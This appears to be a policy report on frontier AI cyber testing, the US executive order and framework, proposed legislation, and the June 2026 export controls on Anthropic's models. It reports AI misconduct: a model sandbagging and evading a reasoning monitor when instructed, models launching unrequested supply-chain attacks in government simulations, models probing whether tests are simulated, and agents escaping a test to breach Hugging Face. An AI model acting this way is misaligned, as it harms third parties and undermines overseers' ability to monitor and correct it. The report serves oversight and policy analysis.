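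The next step is elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability with good tools, instructions and computing power. Testers switch the safeguards off or correct for them, because a refusal can look like a lack of knowledge. For example, in a biology test reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra answered 63 per cent of the questions correctly, below the expert baseline of 80 per cent. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90 per cent.

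The number of attempts matters too. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds one time in five has a 93 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in twelve tries. OpenAI scored the capture-the-flag puzzles on twelve tries and CVE-Bench on one. Scoring on twelve tries is reasonable for an attacker who can retry in private, and scoring on one is reasonable for an intruder who sets off an alarm with each failure.

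Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, so OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound. A newer worry is that a model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When it also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it sandbags unprompted. But OpenAI concedes that it would probably be unable to detect such behaviour reliably, and a government tester with less access to the model would find it harder.

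A model's test score means little without a comparison to what people can do. On one virology test that OpenAI uses, 36 experts averaged 22 per cent. OpenAI set its threshold at 31 per cent, about the level of an expert who beats four-fifths of the others, and Astra scored 56. The February cyber tests relied on a less firm comparison, an in-house specialist's judgement of how much skill each puzzle required. An uplift study is better because it directly measures how much a model helps beginners, by giving one group the model and another only ordinary tools such as a search engine. But it takes volunteers and time, and a new model may come out before the study ends.

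Finally, someone has to decide what score counts as dangerous, which is difficult because the tests are artificial. Like The Last Ones, OpenAI's range had no defenders. It also had less clutter than a network in daily use, which made the right path easier to find. These conditions make a model look more capable than it would be in a real attack. Weak elicitation has the opposite effect, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

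### Acting on "cannot rule out"

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to pass all three tests. In November 2025 OpenAI had said that it expected models to cross the High threshold in the near future, and it was right within three months. But according to its February card, the company had no definitive evidence of High capability and applied the label because it could not rule that capability out. Fortune (2026) reported this caveat alongside a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called the model "our first model that hits 'high'". People who saw only the post would have thought that OpenAI had confirmed the capability.

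The evidence was close to the threshold. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency, which CVE-Bench was meant to measure. It scored 87 per cent on that benchmark, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, the difference is about three attempts out of 102, which chance could easily produce. OpenAI also weighed other evidence, so the label did not depend on this gap alone.

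OpenAI describes passing the tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High. The consequences are easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a new model is really High. Suppose also that every High model passes, along with 30 per cent of weaker ones. Then

P(High given a pass) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 45%

When elicitation is good, tests of this kind are much better at showing that a model is safe than at showing that it is dangerous, and a model that fails has zero chance of being High. But if poor elicitation causes a quarter of High models to fail, a model that fails still has about an 8 per cent chance of being High.

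Whether to act on a 45 per cent chance depends on the stakes. If an attack would cost a hundred times as much as the safeguards that would prevent it, even a 1 per cent chance justifies them. On its own, that reasoning would restrict nearly every model, because nobody can reduce the chance to zero. OpenAI avoids this by tying the precaution to specified results, which it calls "canary thresholds". A government that wants to act on "cannot rule out" needs something similar, or it could use the phrase to justify almost any decision.

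The precautions in February caused fairly little disruption. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and automated monitors sent suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect very little of the traffic. The label may have been a false alarm, in which case the error caused only modest disruption. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls the label a conservative posture and reports that the model completed none of the long attack scenarios in the firm's own test.

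Acting on the same phrase was more disruptive in August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and it began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the threshold. OpenAI released Astra two days later but limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. If the company had waited for the firmer conclusion,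 Astra would have kept running under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

The evidence for Critical was much stronger than it had been for High. The OpenAI system card describes experiments in which specialists supervised Astra for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. Using up to 64 helper agents, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The specialists then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

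Irregular's results for the same model are more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular and OpenAI may use "hardened" differently. OpenAI's definition also requires success against "many" systems, and its published account of the expert tests describes two. Assigning Critical was prudent, but a company that wanted to avoid the label could have disputed the meaning of "hardened" and "many", and its lawyers probably would if the definition were part of a statute.

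By September, less than seven months after the decision they supported, OpenAI had also retired the puzzles and CVE-Bench because scores had become too high to show differences between models. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a harder test of turning known flaws into exploits, possibly in part because it had seen some of the flaws in training. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Keeping a test valid this way takes a lot of work, because the set goes stale as soon as newer models are trained on data that includes those flaws, and this is one argument for keeping government tests secret.

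Even a good test result applies only to a model with particular tools on a particular date. On 29 September, 26 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to the model's card covering a new product called dots, always-on agents that run on the same model. Better tools or longer running times can bring out abilities that earlier tests missed. A rule that requires one test before release will therefore leave part of the risk untested unless it also requires another test after major changes to the product.

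### What a model can do and what it tends to do

All these tests measure what a model can do when told to attack. They don't show what it tends to do when nobody has asked. AISI examined this by placing a pre-release version of Astra in simulations of difficult cyber tests where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models produced all the responses, so Astra could not reach any real system. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block harmful requests, were off.

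On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in these simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

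Those rates mix tendency with ability, since a model has to both try the attack and succeed at it. An earlier AISI result in OpenAI's system card separates the two better. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The model had the same abilities in both cases, but changing its instructions made the attacks thirty times rarer.

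In OpenAI's own experiment, the two models rank the other way round. OpenAI gave them extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks and placed a tempting target nearby that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test after a real incident in which its agents broke into another company's systems, and it trained Astra to pay special attention to staying within permitted limits. Astra's success on a test so close to that incident may not carry over to a different situation. OpenAI added a similar caution to the card six days after publishing it.

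AISI's result also has a weakness, because Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes its surroundings are simulated, the findings are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. However, AISI points out that other developers' models wrongly described their surroundings as simulated before taking forbidden actions in real incidents, and it is running further experiments. AISI also believes that near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, though some agents in that incident broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed.

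A rate that changes thirtyfold with the wording of the instructions is a poor basis for a legal threshold. Capability is steadier, and it determines how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved. Tests of how a model tends to behave are still necessary, because checking customers' identities does not protect against a model that attacks without being asked. These tests are most useful for deciding how closely to monitor a model and what it may connect to.

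### Test scores or likely damage?

The Frontier Model Forum gives several reasons why cyber thresholds are hard to set. Attack and defence both change, so an advanced ability may later become routine defensive practice. Many company policies refer to "significant" or "material" help for attackers, but there is no agreement on how much help that is. Several mention well-protected targets, but there is no common standard for what counts as well protected. The policies focus on unskilled attackers and say little about experienced state groups, which could do the most harm. The Forum concludes that no single test can show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers should weigh several kinds of evidence.

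Developers fund the Forum, and vague terms leave them more freedom to decide for themselves. Still, the disagreement over Astra and "hardened" targets is what the Forum's report would lead one to expect. Some of the vagueness looks fixable. OpenAI's specialists showed one way to fix it when they repeated the browser test on the official release. Any tester can check whether a target is "the current official release with its normal protections", and that definition keeps up with improvements in the software. A government could publish a list of such targets and state how many a model must defeat.

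Other markers need replacing, including the discovery of zero-days, which the Forum found nearly every company treats as a major threshold. According to Meserole, AI systems had been finding zero-days since 2024, so a rule based on discovery alone would have applied long before Mythos. A more informative marker is whether a model can reliably turn these flaws into working attacks.

A different proposal is to tie thresholds to the damage a model is likely to cause, as in the expected-harm formula of Anterola and colleagues, described earlier. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts, lists frameworks that connect AI capabilities to cyber outcomes among the field's priorities. Several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells AI testing, and the paper discloses this conflict of interest.

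A damage threshold is attractive because damage is what the public cares about. Unlike a benchmark score, it can also take account of how widely a developer releases a model and of improvements in defence.

Estimates of the damage a model would add can be too uncertain to show whether it exceeds a legal limit. Suppose criminals make a million attempts a year, a model raises their success rate from 2 to 3 per cent, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The model then adds $1 billion of damage a year. If the true number of attempts could be anywhere from 300,000 to 3 million, the estimate ranges from $300 million to $3 billion. If the legal limit were $1 billion, the developer could defend an estimate below it and the regulator could defend one above it. Further tests of the model would not resolve the disagreement, because they don't measure how many attempts criminals make.

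Damage estimates are therefore more useful for setting a threshold than for deciding whether a particular model has crossed it. OpenAI already does something similar. It defines its Critical level by what a model can do, but designs its safeguards around scenarios such as a self-spreading attack on widely used software or a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. A government could estimate which abilities would cause unacceptable damage, design a test for them, and revise the estimate and the test every year or when defences change. Developers would then dispute the number of future attacks when officials set the threshold, rather than each time a new model was ready for release.

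## How does the United States framework work?

The United States tests frontier models for hacking ability under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. A developer can show the government an unreleased model. If the model exceeds a secret threshold, officials get early access to it and help choose the first outside organisations to use it. No developer has to take part. The section of the order that sets this up is fewer than 400 words long. Much of how it works therefore depends on a second document, which agencies finished in August but did not publish.

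### What the order provides

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the work on frontier models to the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. The Pentagon acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, and Homeland Security through its cyber defence agency, CISA. The Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, has only a consulting role.

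The three departments had 60 days to build a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Read strictly, this wording gives the director power over the threshold, while a later clause leaves "the Federal Government" to decide whether a particular model meets it. A law-firm briefing on Mondaq, a legal news site, appears to treat both decisions as the director's.

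The departments also had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. It lets a developer ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and join officials in choosing the "trusted partners" that get the model early. The order also tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain covered models where appropriate, so a designation marks a model both as dangerous and as something defenders should have.

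Under section 3(c), officials cannot rely on section 3 to require a licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. But section 5 leaves every agency's other legal powers intact, and ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against Anthropic's two most advanced models.

The 30 days in the order come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", a phrase which implies that the government is one of the partners. News reports often get this timing wrong. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes companies sharing models before public release, and Semafor refers to an assessment 30 days before release. Public release may come much later than release to partners. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners on 7 April, and eight weeks later it was still only widening the group, from roughly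 50 organisations to 200. If a developer handled a covered model the same way, officials could have it nearly three months before the public.

### From ninety days to thirty

Trump had begun his term by rescinding President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that some tasks in the new order resemble those in the rescinded one. The new order is narrower and focuses on cyberattacks and critical infrastructure.

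In March 2026 the White House issued a National Policy Framework for AI, with recommendations for Congress. On national security, the Congressional Research Service quotes only a mild proposal for plans "to mitigate potential concerns" in consultation with industry. Government testing relied on voluntary agreements. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after public release. These agreements did not cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the test results.

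Mythos changed the politics in April. Officials worried about cyberattacks argued with officials who opposed regulation, and the administration reversed itself several times in public. The White House postponed a signing ceremony in May, according to *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* (Duque, 2026). Earlier drafts had reportedly given the government 90 days with each model. The final version cut this to 30 days, which the Mondaq briefing describes as the most significant change and a compromise between the two camps.

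*Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, supports the cut, arguing that 90 days is longer than a product cycle. The measured pace of progress also supports it. If the cyber time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as British testers estimated in February, it grows by about 55 per cent in 90 days and 16 per cent in 30. A longer review would therefore leave defenders waiting for a model that rivals might soon overtake.

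Thirty days is also enough for a lot of testing. OpenAI's specialists needed little more than a day to see GPT-6 Astra build a working attack on a browser. But a month is probably too short to study how much a model helps beginners, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify every risk.

The order extended the earlier agreements. It also moved the main decision from a civilian standards body to an intelligence agency, the NSA, and gave officials a part in choosing a model's first users. The NSA can draw on its secret knowledge of foreign attackers, but as a result outsiders cannot check the test.

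### What is known of the August framework

The departments met their deadline of 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start to use it. According to Semafor, officials had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reported that it was still unclear which models the framework covers.

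People who spoke anonymously to Politico said the vetting would apply only to top-tier products from American developers and would exempt lower-cost software, according to Semafor. If so, the framework leaves out Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that has completed a simulated attack on a network.

Leaving out Chinese models is a fairly minor gap, because a Chinese company would be unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model, and the NSA can test a model without permission once its developer has published the parameters. The exemption for cheaper American models is harder to justify, because a small model can still be highly capable, as o1-mini was at coding.

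### One model, step by step

Suppose in March 2027 an American developer has nearly finished a powerful model called Alder. The steps below follow the published order, and the secret framework may fill some of the gaps.

The company first decides whether to take part. The order does not require it to tell the government that Alder exists, and there is no penalty for declining. Officials could test Alder after its release, as any customer could, and declare it covered, but the label alone would impose no duty on the company.

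However, the Mondaq briefing expects participation to become nearly compulsory in practice, because a company that refused might face national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. In *The Gate With No Test Suite*, sacredloopjason reports that the administration pressed Meta by email because it was the only major American developer without a review agreement. This claim is weak evidence because it comes from a personal newsletter.

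If the company takes part, the government runs its benchmark on Alder. The order doesn't specify how many attempts Alder gets, which tools it may use or whether its safeguards are on, although each of these can change the result. It also doesn't specify which version to test. If Alder improves after its test, as Mythos Preview appears to have done, nobody has to test it again.

If the NSA director designates Alder, the company may believe the result is wrong, perhaps because the model had seen some of the test's software flaws in training. It may be unable to check, since agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate". The framework provides no appeal, no deadline for a decision and no procedure for lifting a designation after defences improve. The company's simplest remedy is to leave the process, since under section 5(c) the order creates no rights enforceable in court and a lawsuit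 would have to rest on some other law.

If it stays, officials get Alder for up to 30 days, so a three-day review would comply. This stage has no pass mark either, so Alder cannot formally fail it. Even if testers find that the model can break into well-defended banks, the order neither lets them delay the release nor requires the company to add safeguards. It also has no rule for an extension, so if the tests are unfinished after 30 days, officials can only ask the company to wait.

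OpenAI received such a request for GPT-5.6 before the framework was complete. The company had planned an open launch, but on 26 June 2026 it gave the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts the episode and treats it as de facto government approval. The delay was short, at twelve days, but the request came two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic, so it is hard to know how free OpenAI felt to refuse.

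Alder's developer and the government then choose the trusted partners. The order contains no criteria for partners, no limit on their number and no way to settle disagreements, for example if the company wants to include a foreign bank that officials distrust. Conner also considers it an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to Britain, whose testers examined a version of Astra before its release.

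The order has no rule for how long the partners have Alder before everyone else gets it, or for a developer that skips the partner stage and publishes the model's parameters immediately. After release, the company can give Alder new tools without another review.

Some of these gaps are sensible, because an order that fixed the number of attempts or named the test would have gone out of date within months. But the order could have specified who hears an appeal and what happens when the 30 days run out, since neither requires a forecast of AI progress.

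### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The order mainly concerns what outsiders might do with a model. By the autumn of 2026 officials also had to consider what models might do inside the companies that build them. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 29 September the White House announced an Accord on companies' internal controls, which is voluntary, like the order's framework. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it.

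The signatories met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. The companies are also to announce by that date how they will introduce controls that, among other things, stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

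The auditors are therefore due a month before the minimum standards. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that the companies stressed the need to develop standards for auditing the controls, and that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum. Nvidia and SpaceX were not members of the Forum in June. An auditor that is hired by the company and has no agreed standard to apply can still find obvious failures, but it would have a hard time telling its client that the controls were inadequate.

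Responsibility within the government also shifted. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that on 4 October Trump put Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton already oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. The Force's job includes "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. SI stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The Force is also to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious groups. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that in November the Justice Department created a task force to work with Clayton against foreign states, criminal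 organisations and fraudsters who misuse American AI.

Some evidence suggests that voluntary contacts produce information. On 2 December the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and found no immediate and widespread threat. The statement did not identify the systems affected, so outsiders cannot check that judgement. The agencies also depended on the companies choosing to disclose the discoveries, and a company with more to lose might not have done so.

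### What Congress could put in its place

Two bills in the House of Representatives would give the government powers that the order lacks. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also give the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to use against an "imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would make companies keep the ability to shut their systems down (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

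In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released six principles for governing frontier AI, which are not yet a bill (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a September Reuters report about a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

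Companies have written proposals too. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came out on the day Trump signed the order. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a draft bill that Anthropic has privately shared with members of Congress. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper that circulated in Washington in November, has no named author, so readers cannot tell whose interests it might serve.

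| Proposal | Coverage | Testing and oversight | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Safety assessments, independent audits and incident reports | Commerce can suspend or restrict development, release or internal use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year | Incident reports within 15 days | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident |
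| Cantwell's principles | Frontier models, including open-source ones | Continuous testing by government and outside groups, with audits | Undecided |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The most capable models | CAISI evaluation before public release, with yearly audits | None |
| Anthropic's draft | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Company tests and regular review by registered evaluators | Commerce can ask a federal judge to halt a model |
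| November paper | Companies developing the most advanced models | Federal examiners working inside the companies | None stated |

A strict reading of the Kill Switch Act's revenue test would exempt a new model in its first months, when people know least about it, because the model earned nothing in the previous year. Lawmakers could avoid this by counting the revenue of earlier versions.

The Hugging Face breach is a real case for testing the proposals. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but the bill would probably not have applied. It covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing, whereas the breach began during a test of an unreleased model. OpenAI's June blueprint has a similar gap because its duty to report incidents covers only deployed models, although it also calls for periodic outside assessments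 that would examine internal use. OpenAI's October proposals cite the breach as a reason for stronger security standards across the industry.

Other proposals come closer. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power extends to internal use, though the breach may not have been grave enough to trigger it. Cantwell's standards would address agents that escape from secure testing environments, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The November paper proposes placing examiners with full access inside the companies while they build their models, which would give the best chance of noticing such a test before it goes wrong. It would also require the most from the government, because people who can do that work are scarce and AI companies pay them well.

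OpenAI's plan has the clearest process for testing before release but would not let the testers block a release. CAISI would evaluate each of the most capable models and recommend safeguards, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of the plan, argues that the requirement would bind companies only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. Khan also warns that many of the measurements it relies on do not exist yet. If Congress set aside state laws before CAISI was ready, neither state nor federal rules would be working. Even so, publication would put pressure on a company that ignored a serious finding, which nothing in the order does.

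Anthropic's draft would let the government stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of very serious harm, which the draft sets at over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Other federal agencies would lose the power to suspend a model. After its experience in June, Anthropic has an obvious interest in making the Commerce Department get a judge's approval. That requirement would still be a safeguard for any company, provided the court could rule within hours during an attack.

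Penalties are the least developed part of most proposals. The Kill Switch Act specifies fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. The smallest system covered, one that earns $500 million a year, brings in about $1.4 million a day, which is less than the ordinary maximum fine. For a company that earned $50 billion a year, the $20 million fine would be about a seventh of daily revenue, which it might pay for a while to protect its lead. Cantwell's staff have mentioned civil or criminal penalties without choosing between them. OpenAI's blueprint calls for "enforceable consequences" but doesn't specify them. The November paper proposes civil liability for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks or recklessly ignore warning signs, in a passage mainly about military and intelligence work.

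The same paper proposes that agencies publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Each level would carry required safeguards, which would address the complaint that developers now choose their own. But an AI model's hazard is harder to measure than that of nuclear material, which officials can weigh, and it can increase when someone gives the model better software tools. A first scale within six months looks possible for cyber risks, where tests are most advanced, if officials expect to revise it often. For loss of control, officials would have much less existing work to build on.

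### What the elections changed

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

Passing a strong law takes more than a majority. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a vote, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. If every Democrat voted in favour, a bill would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override a veto.

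The FRONTIER Act may lose its Republican co-author as a result. Trahan is rewriting it so that federal rules would displace only weaker state laws, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. The new version would please more Democrats, but without a Republican co-author it is less likely to attract the Republican support it needs. The Kill Switch Act gained a more powerful sponsor when House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. He wants it passed before the old Congress ends on 3 January, or he will have to reintroduce it.

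Cantwell's principles gained the most, because she is in line to lead the Commerce Committee and would decide which bills it considers. Its outgoing Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, has said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Democrats disagree about whether to create a special committee on AI. Some senators want one, but several incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their own authority.

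Wiblin, who favours strong regulation, expects a veto-proof bill on frontier models to be very hard to pass at present levels of concern. He thinks measures to protect whistleblowers, report incidents to Congress and possibly require shutdown controls have a better chance, and he suggests attaching measures to spending bills that Congress has to pass. The government would learn more from incident reports about what goes wrong inside the companies, but the reports would not let a developer challenge the NSA's decision or give officials a clear power to stop a model that alarmed them.

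## What happened when the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026?

On Tuesday 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its newest model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of partners for defensive security work. That Friday evening the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before any foreign person used either version, and within hours both were off for everyone. They came back in stages, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026):

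| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | Open to selected partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Approved US organisations may use it again |
| 1 July | Back worldwide, with tighter safeguards | Anthropic and officials still discussing access for other partners |

### From the first letter to the last

Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic the order in a letter. It required a licence for exports or transfers "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). That included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend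 access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to a person familiar with the company cited in Nolan's *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's* (2026). It could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it suspended access for Americans too.

Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. Fortune (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a hands-off role in the talks, which helped to reduce friction. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. The letter lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable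 5 in place. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June.

Fable 5 returned with a new filter trained to catch the technique that had alarmed the government. Anthropic reports that the filter blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. If the rate were exactly 99 per cent and each try were independent, somebody who tried 100 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. But repeated tries are easier to notice, and Anthropic says that whatever gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The filter also stops ordinary users' harmless requests more often during routine programming and passes them to an older model.

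Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed ten days before the first letter, is voluntary, but Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" in his letter, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Anthropic had also done much of what the order asks. It gave the government a preview of the model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), a law-firm briefing that questions how voluntary the review now is. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. If so, taking part in the review gave Anthropic three days of certainty. But the order's framework was still seven weeks from completion, so officials had no agreed procedure for a problem that appeared after release.

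The letter changed how companies could interpret the order. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. In July, a congressman asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's pathway (S&P Global, 2026).

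### The legal instrument

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally requires. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the letters usually concern specific buyers and often come before broader public rules.

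The letter relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The other is a regulation that allows a licence requirement when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers see some factual support for that concern in public information about the models' hacking abilities. They found no precedent for applying the regulation worldwide, as the letter did by requiring a licence even for users in countries such as Canada.

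It is also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three possibilities:

- The model's weights, or trained parameters, fit export law best. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would affect foreign employees and hardly anyone else.
- Some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology, for example instructions for using an attack tool. That would justify blocking those answers. It would justify blocking every foreign user only if the model's filters could not be trusted.
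- The use of the model itself might count as an export, even though the customer receives only answers.

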